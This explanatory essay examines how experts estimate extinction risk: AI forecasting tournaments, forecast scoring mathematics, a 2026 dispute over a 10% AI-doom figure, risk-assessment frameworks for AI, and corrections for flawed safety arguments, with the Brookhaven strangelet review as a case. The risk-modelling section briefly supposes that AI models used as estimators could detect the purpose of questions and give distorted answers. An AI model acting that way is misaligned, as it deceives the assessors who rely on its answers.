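Without suitable past cases or a theory, a forecaster can still offer a subjective probability. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements about extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants gave answers on AI that ranged from 0% to about 75%. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics.

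Over several months the participants estimated probabilities and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers paid them for persuading each other. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, and no one would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict what other forecasters will say. In earlier trials, on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

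The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above | Expected deaths at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% | 246 million |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% | 31 million |

The AI experts' upper figure is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower figure. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and the organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money offered for persuading others. In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

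Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might produce. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model for the step from powerful AI to disaster. The two groups' failure to persuade each other supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there was little evidence both groups would accept, although it doesn't indicate which group was closer to the truth.

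They also doubt that reciprocal scoring will work as well next time. It depends on forecasters having no better way to predict one another than to work out the right answer. Now that the institute has published the medians, a forecaster can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little. If future estimates cluster more tightly, it could be because forecasters copied the published figures.

By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance by then, and the AI experts about 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters, because in past research subject experts had forecast less well than trained generalists. The experts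 were less wrong on this question, but it concerned mathematics rather than extinction, and the institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

The institute also found that the wording of a question can greatly change the answer. When members of the public stated the probability of extinction as a percentage, their median answer was a few per cent. When others used a scale that included very small probabilities and gave familiar examples of rare events, the median was less than one in 10 million. Many people who write "1%" apparently mean only that something is very unlikely. An effect this large could reverse the verdict on the laboratory's experiment.

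The verdict can also depend on how the laboratory combines opinions. Suppose it asks ten physicists, and nine say one in a billion while the tenth says 1%. If the laboratory uses the median, which is one in a billion, the experiment goes ahead. If it uses the average, which is about 1 in 1,000, there are 8.2 million expected deaths and it must cancel. The tenth physicist's estimate then decides the matter, and the laboratory cannot calculate whether that person is a crank or the only one who noticed the problem. A larger panel may not help, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, its members may all share the same bias.

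### Whether a track record can expose an overestimate

A weather forecaster does not have to explain each forecast, because anyone can check the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor have two objections to trusting estimates of extinction risk on the same basis when they come from forecasters who have done well on other questions. One is the reference-class problem again. If someone with a superb record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

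Their other objection is mathematical. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who assess events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take to detect from their scores that F is the better forecaster.

A forecaster's logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gave the actual outcome 99% scores −0.01, and someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6, so scores closer to zero are better. F and G differ only on events with a probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. F's average advantage is about 0.0025 on those events, and therefore about 0.000025 over all events.

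Such a small difference is lost in chance variation. A single score typically varies by about 0.3, depending on which events occur. Averaging over *n* forecasts divides this variation by the square root of *n*, so it falls below 0.000025 only when *n* is more than a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the required number is on the order of a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare events from a track record.

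The figure of a hundred million is based on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. If they answered the same questions, luck would mostly affect them equally, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened.

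So a contest made up of rare events could expose G, but ordinary contests can't, because their questions are mainly about events with a fair chance of happening. But even a contest of rare events would be about earthquakes, bankruptcies and coups, and would show only that a forecaster is good at predicting those. The reference-class objection is therefore the more damaging objection to forecasts of extinction.

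Forecasters also have an incentive to avoid very low numbers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. An unsure forecaster does best to report the average of the probabilities they consider possible, and high values dominate an average. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the average is 3.4%, although the middle value is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor count this among the reasons to expect inflated figures. However, the average is the correct number for calculating expected deaths, so a forecaster who reports 3.4% has not exaggerated.

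Their remaining reasons for expecting overestimates concern who makes the forecasts. People often go into AI research because they think AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Many keen forecasters also belong to circles that worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but find them less persuasive and leave them aside, since the people who want restrictions are the ones citing high numbers. The tournament's results on the Mathematical Olympiad are an example of underestimation.

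### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of stated probabilities say that the alternative is vaguer language, which people interpret in very different ways. Richards Heuer, an American intelligence analyst, reported that 23 NATO officers differed widely on what phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly" meant. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but one that is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people interpret numbers just as differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic, which implies a ceiling of about 0.015%, or 1.2 million expected deaths.

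People also commit themselves more when they state their estimates in numbers rather than words. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction by AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic can consistently raise the estimate of extinction to at most one in 10,000, because the initial chance of both events happening can't be more than one in a million. Someone who began at 10% and gave the attack an 80% chance can go no higher than 12.5%. The two would still disagree about extinction after the attack, but everyone could see that the second person's view of AI had produced the better forecast.

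Forecasts of unusual events have sometimes been more useful than commentary. In December 2021 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can follow evidence when past cases are a poor guide. But they had advantages that forecasters of extinction lack: wars have happened many times, troops were visibly gathering at the border, and the answer arrived within weeks.

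Another reply is that discrediting an estimate of 10% does not show that the risk is small, because an unreliable estimate could be too high or too low. A second reader of the essay made this point against Narayanan and Kapoor, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the danger if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Many people would accept that principle, but it is not evidence about how likely extinction is. A government may have good political reasons for declining to act until someone produces a reliable number, but in cost-benefit terms it is treating the probability as zero.

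### How an assumption became an estimate

The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, gave future welfare slightly less weight for each year of delay because humanity might no longer exist to enjoy it. Its economists assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. They chose this figure without studying how humanity might die out, because they needed a value for their model.

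An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% over a century. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, used the figure in a report on global catastrophes, and newspapers and magazines reported that an average person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. By then the assumption looked like a scholarly finding. The arithmetic was right at every stage, so a reader could find the mistake only by going back to the original report and asking why the number was there.

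### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, adding that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

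The 10% figure was not unusual among AI researchers, and Hinton and others had given similar ones for years, but the audience was now different. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people took the post for a blunder, or for a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's products sound powerful a few weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Coxon had anticipated the second charge. In the post, which the article quotes, he denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that senior people sounded more worried in private than in the press. Neither side's account of the motives helps determine whether 10% is a good estimate.

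In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to the number itself, arguing that a probability from the head of a research team implies expertise and evidence, and that here there was neither. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger finished university in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years in AI research. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong, but without "a made-up probability".

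The remark about youth is the weakest part of the case, because high estimates do not come only from beginners. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, gives 10% to 20%. But his experience does not give him a method either, and he calls such estimates wild guesses, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Scribner found estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

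One defence is that outsiders misread the number. Axios explains that a researcher who says 10% may be using it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. This makes the statement more reasonable but less useful for arithmetic. If Hubinger would have been equally comfortable with 1% or 50%, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 82 million to 4.1 billion. Even the lowest figure would justify very expensive precautions. To reject that conclusion, critics have to argue that the true probability is thousands of times lower, not just that 10% is imprecise.

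Axios also asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. Nobody would accept this from an aircraft maker. The comparison hides a difference in evidence, since Boeing could base its figure on millions of flights and tests of every part. But it also reminds readers that in aviation the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe, and that a company that said it could not estimate the danger would not be allowed to carry passengers.

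As in 2016, the claim changed slightly when it was reported. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and gives the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's sentence stating the figure contains no such condition. A 10% chance is much more alarming if developers have done their best on safety than if they have neglected it.

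Before this dispute, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet addressed the complaint that such probabilities are merely subjective. The post calls the complaint misguided, but suggests that instead of arguing about it, people who worry about AI could try to produce numbers that would be acceptable under society's normal procedures for dealing with risk. Several groups of researchers are trying to do this.

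### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start by explaining why reactor methods do not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power station into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this with a neural network. A network's behaviour also changes when its developers retrain it, and a capable system may get around a safeguard in ways its designers never considered. They write that, for a traditional assessor, this is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

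They therefore replace the list of components with a list of a system's characteristics, in four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has, such as facts about viruses or computer security. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet. Impact domains are the parts of the world that could be harmed, from people's health to the power grid. Assessors take each characteristic in turn, imagine it at the highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from both incompetence, as when a system misjudges conditions in a nuclear plant, and competence, as when it plans a successful attack.

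For each danger, the assessors describe a pathway from the system to the harm. They work forwards from a capability and backwards from a disaster, much as reactor engineers do with event trees and fault trees. They then estimate the probability of each step. In a simple case, the probability of harm is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that the misuse leads to the harm. If these are 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 1 in 2,000. Tests can inform some of these estimates. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how often an attacker would.

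Because the evidence is thin, the assessors choose a tenfold range of probability, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, rather than an exact figure. They also choose one of six severity classes, the highest of which starts at 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. In the highest severity class, a danger is at level 9 if its probability is above 1 in 100. The level falls by one for each further hundredfold drop in probability, so a danger with a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million is at level 6.

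This table would give the laboratory little help. It has no band for the laboratory's estimate of one in a billion, because the bands stop at one in 100 million and resume at one in a trillion, a band for things like perpetual motion machines. If the laboratory raised its estimate to between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the table would assign level 6 throughout that range, although the experiment would fail the price test at the top, with 820 expected deaths, and pass at the bottom, with 82.

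Wisakanto and colleagues would probably not see this as a defect. They argue that, for global catastrophes, the size of the possible harm and a reasoned case that it is plausible matter much more to a decision than the precision of the estimate. This is true over a wide range of probabilities, since the expected deaths far outweigh $10 billion whether the chance is 1% or 1 in 100,000. But it stops being true near 1 in 12 million, and an assessor who calls a danger "plausible" without estimating its probability can't tell whether it is above or below that threshold.

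Under the framework, a team that cannot settle a disagreement through discussion should keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified, to avoid understating the danger. This may suit a regulator looking for the worst problems, but it biases a calculation of expected value, and the bias grows if assessors choose high values at several steps and then multiply them. Reviewers had already found the same habit in the Reactor Safety Study. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, which at least lets later readers see where a number came from. They left later studies to test whether separate teams assessing the same system would reach similar results.

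### Scenario models, Bayesian networks and the problem of validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Wisakanto co-wrote, reports the results of a workshop with 22 experts on AI, security and risk. It deals mainly with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with some ways of losing control of AI. It compares two kinds of model but does not give a probability of extinction.

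A scenario model follows one kind of attack from beginning to end. The modellers estimate how often criminals attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. They use historical data to set a baseline for attacks without AI, then ask experts how much an AI system's score on a relevant test, such as a set of hacking problems, should raise each estimate. Each estimate is a range, and a computer draws values from these ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

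A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors, such as the skill of attackers, the capability of an AI system and the quality of defences, with arrows from causes to effects. For every factor, the modellers state the probability of each of its values, given the values of the factors that directly influence it. When they get new evidence about one factor, they can recalculate the probabilities of the others. The method suits a regulator who wants to know whether a risk has crossed some limit. But the tables of probabilities grow very quickly as modellers add causes. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

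Most current models treat their estimates as independent, a weakness they share with early reactor studies. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections between quantities takes a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and there are hardly any data for estimating these connections.

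The models also omit some scenarios, because nobody can list every way in which AI might cause a catastrophe, so their totals are likely to be too low. Workshop participants suggested treating many current results as lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to justify a precaution, but a laboratory that wants permission to go ahead needs an upper bound to show that its system is safe.

The hardest problem is validation, or checking a model's predictions against what happens. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with the record of floods, but the catastrophes that AI modellers study have not occurred, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for a catastrophe in order to test the model would defeat its purpose. Reactor analysts had a few meltdowns to compare with their forecasts, but they could not agree on what the comparison meant.

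Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which guesses affect the result most. They can test single steps by experiment, for example by measuring how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI system. They can also build several models on different assumptions. If the estimates of total damage differ but the same precaution comes out best in every model, a government may know enough to choose it. Comparing models can expose a bad one, but models that share a mistaken assumption will also produce matching results.

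Few experts understand both AI and fields such as biological weapons, so some modellers have begun using language models to produce the estimates instead. In some studies, these estimates have been close to those of human experts. But the models are similar to the systems being assessed, and as they become more capable they might detect the purpose of the questions and give distorted answers. Modellers would have trouble noticing this without a record of real events to check the answers against.

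Although these problems remain unsolved, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, already calls on signatories that develop the most advanced AI systems to model and estimate the large-scale risks from those systems. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code tells them to use "state of the art" methods without defining the term, and specialists disagree about what those methods are.

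## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

The laboratory's safety report puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion. The laboratory may have checked every assumption it could think of, but it can't have allowed for a mistake that it failed to notice. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Whoever decides about the experiment needs a probability that also allows for the argument being wrong, and that probability can be a thousand times higher.

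### The correction

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed. To get the total probability, the assessor works out the probability of each case and adds them:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the one in a billion from the safety report. Ord and colleagues use the same figure in their example, and suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If a million planets each had a laboratory with an equally convincing report, about 1,000 of the laboratories would be relying on a flawed argument, and on average one of those would destroy its planet. The other 999,000 would together cause about 0.001 catastrophes on average. The corrected probability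 is just over one in a million.

For the $10 billion experiment, this means about 8,200 expected deaths instead of 8.2. Cancelling would cost about $1.2 million per death averted, less than the $14.2 million the US Department of Transportation would pay. The experiment now fails the price test by a factor of almost 12, whereas it passed by a factor of 86 before the correction.

The calculated risk of one in a billion hardly affects this result. If the laboratory's physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the corrected figure would still be one in a million. To lower it much, they would have to reduce the chance of a flaw or show that a flaw would probably be harmless. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the experiment passes the price test only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below about 1 in 12,000.

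One objection is that a flawed argument could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. Doubt lowers extremely high estimates in the same way. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom from AI had a 1 in 10 chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk in that case were 50%, the corrected figure would be 95%. A small chance of a flaw barely changes an estimate of 10%, so the correction matters little to people who, like Hubinger, already think the risk is substantial.

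### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newton's law of gravity. The model applies that law to the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid, the Earth and any other bodies the astronomers include. The calculations turn the model into a probability of impact. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's law is usually adequate for asteroids, even though Einstein's theory is more accurate.

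The argument is sound only if nothing has gone wrong in any of these parts, so

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. A slip in arithmetic is equally likely whether or not the theory is right, so C needs no condition. If the laboratory puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 5 in 10,000 for the model and 4 in 10,000 for the calculations, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1 in 1,000. Separating the parts is useful because they need different remedies. A second team that repeats the arithmetic will probably catch a slip, but if it uses the same theory it will repeat any mistake in that too.

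Scientists have made serious mistakes of every kind. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was only 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity supplies extra heat. In 1954 Los Alamos weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

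Nobody has measured how often risk assessments contain such errors, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues therefore consider 1 in 1,000 a rather optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw.

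The comparison is loose. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the retraction rate is too low, but most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying that may not have changed any conclusion. Physicists writing a safety report also have more time than a nurse giving an injection. A commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post about the paper on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, added that other scientists examine collider safety papers much more closely than ordinary ones. A laboratory could reasonably claim that its chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the corrected risk would be about 1 in 10 million, and the experiment would still narrowly fail the price test.

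### The strangelet scare

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether Brookhaven's new collider might create a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his reply, but added that the collider might produce "strangelets" and that people might worry these would behave like ice-9, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. Wilczek called this implausible too, but newspapers took up the story. Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger.

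The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of particles called up quarks and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists have suggested that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, might destroy the Earth. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It could then capture electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. Once heavy enough, it would sink to the centre of the Earth and keep growing until the whole planet had become a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons around it, like an ordinary nucleus, and do no harm.

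The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in large amounts, lumps small enough to come out of a collision (strangelets) must last long enough to start absorbing nuclei, these lumps must be negatively charged, and the collider must be able to make them. The panel considered every condition unlikely and the last one especially so, because the collisions are so hot that producing a strangelet in them would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. Under one model, even with generous assumptions, a suitable strangelet would appear about once in 10^46 collisions. The collider was to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, which makes the chance about 2 in 10^35.

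An estimate like that depends on the model being right, so the panel also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for about 5 billion years. In that time, iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar soil at the collider's energy about 2 × 10^22 times. Most strangelets from such a collision would break up before they came to rest, so the panel counted only one collision in a million, which leaves 2 × 10^16. If each of those had a 1 in 2 × 10^16 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would have received one on average. The Moon has survived, so the panel took this chance as an upper limit. Over the collider's 2 × 10^11 collisions, that limit amounts to a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet.

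The limit varied with the assumptions. The lowest was 2 in 100 billion, for iron nuclei at lower energies, where the panel thought strangelets were more likely to form. But the collider would use gold, and when the panel counted only gold nuclei arriving at the collider's energy, there had been too few collisions to set a limit.

Dar and colleagues noticed another gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, a fast particle strikes a stationary one, so any strangelet produced would move fast and probably break apart. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and Dar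 and colleagues used that rate to derive their limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years.

They concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the risk were as high as their limit allowed, the collider would cause one catastrophe on average in that time, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The star argument also had a gap, which Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged in their revised report. A strangelet might last long enough to start a disaster in a laboratory but decay in space long before it became part of a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and found more gaps. For example, strangelets might break up more easily than nuclei do, or collisions with hydrogen in space might make them harmless. More generally, he argued that nobody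 can derive a limit from observations alone. Anyone who claims a limit of 2 in 100 million has to be about that certain of every assumption behind it, and neither group had tried to show that it was.

In their revised report, published a few months before Kent's paper, Jaffe and colleagues called the assumptions needed to undermine the observational evidence bizarre or contrived, and argued that none of them made the collider any more likely to produce strangelets. They conceded that there was no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk, but thought basic physics ruled it out anyway.

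Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the star argument. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk of 2 in a billion that the argument was meant to establish. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the physicists' safety case that experts had missed for years. However often such disasters destroy planets, observers always live on one that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the Earth's age. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the limit from the star argument.

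### The reassurances that the panel withdrew

The first version of the panel's report, from September 1999, was more confident about the observations. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quotes its conclusion that the disasters were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". The weakest of the limits from the Moon was then 1 in 10,000, which the panel wrote left "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk meant 600,000 expected deaths.

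Kent guesses that the four eminent physicists on the panel wrote this because they mistook evidence against near-certain disaster for overwhelming evidence of safety. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would have received one dangerous strangelet on average and had a 37% chance of escaping. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit should have been about three times higher.

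After Kent criticised the report, the panel deleted the reassurance. Better calculations had lowered the weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths, but the panel now said that it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent was satisfied with the science but not with the public policy. He understood that the government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original report.

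Evidence since then has favoured the physicists' theory. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), dedicated searches at Brookhaven and CERN found no strangelets. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which CERN used in assessing its larger Large Hadron Collider, argues that the Brookhaven data count strongly against the mechanisms by which a collider might have made them. Both colliders have also run for years without disaster, but this is much weaker evidence, because even someone who put the risk at one in a million expected the Earth to survive.

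### Why a limit is not an estimate

De Rújula called it "absurd" to turn the limit of 2 in 100 million into 120 expected deaths, and he would have been right if Kent had meant the 120 deaths as a prediction. A manufacturer that tests 300 parachutes without a failure can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are defective, but has no reason to believe that 1% are. Likewise, the observations of stars are compatible with zero risk.

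Kent multiplies for a different purpose, to test whether the limit is reassuring enough by itself. He argues that anyone who relies on it alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were as high as the limit allows. Few people would accept a collider on those terms, so those who accept this one must also believe the theory.

The laboratory could try to combine the two arguments. Suppose physicists are 99.9% sure that dangerous strangelets can't exist, and observations of stars limit the risk to 2 in 100 million even if they can. The combined limit is 2 in 100 billion, or 0.12 expected deaths among 6 billion people. But Kent warns that the theory and the observations are not independent. Physicists might be wrong about both whether strangelets exist and how they behave in space because of the same mistake, and then the limit from the stars would fail too.

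The physicist Arthur Compton gave a numerical estimate, but it had even less support. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. In an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

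Kent could not find any such calculation. The Los Alamos report on the question, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, gave no probability. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, they found that the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion could supply it. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at wartime Los Alamos, about Compton's number. Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

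As far as Kent knows, Compton never publicly corrected the interview, so he probably did regard three in a million as roughly the largest risk worth taking for the bomb. This is evidence about his attitude to risk, but not about how likely the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere.

After Brookhaven's experience, CERN stopped giving probabilities. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that the organisation's chief science officer said officials were told to describe the chance of disaster as zero, not as very small. This stopped people from mistaking a limit for an estimate, and physicists no longer had to say how large a risk to the Earth is acceptable. But the safety argument could still be wrong. If the laboratory's report called extinction impossible, P(X|A) would be zero, but the chance of a flaw in the argument would still contribute one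 in a million to the probability of extinction.

Physicists have had to replace their safety arguments about black holes more than once. In 1999, during the Brookhaven scare, they said no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, other physicists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN then argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, and commissioned new work after a prominent theorist questioned the theory of evaporation. Johnson sees a pattern of confident conclusions followed by new justifications, and quotes the CERN theorist John Ellis calling the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Authors who know what answer they are expected to reach are more likely to miss a flaw. However, none of these changes revealed a real danger.

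### Invented catastrophes

The correction seems to make any imaginary danger look serious. One of Schneier's readers invented a danger called the "pencilet", in which dropping a pencil fast enough turns all matter in the universe into pencils. The reader assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that physicists are wrong to reject this and, if they are wrong, a 1 in 10 chance that pencilets are real. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths among 6 billion people. Another reader observed that if 1 in 10,000 papers is wrong, and someone publishes a paper proving that no pink unicorn will impale them, their chance of being impaled does not become 1 in 10,000.

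Both jokes are about P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. The error rates of journals and hospitals are some guide to how often arguments fail, but not to how dangerous a collider is if its safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give this term, and in their example they simply chose 1 in 1,000.

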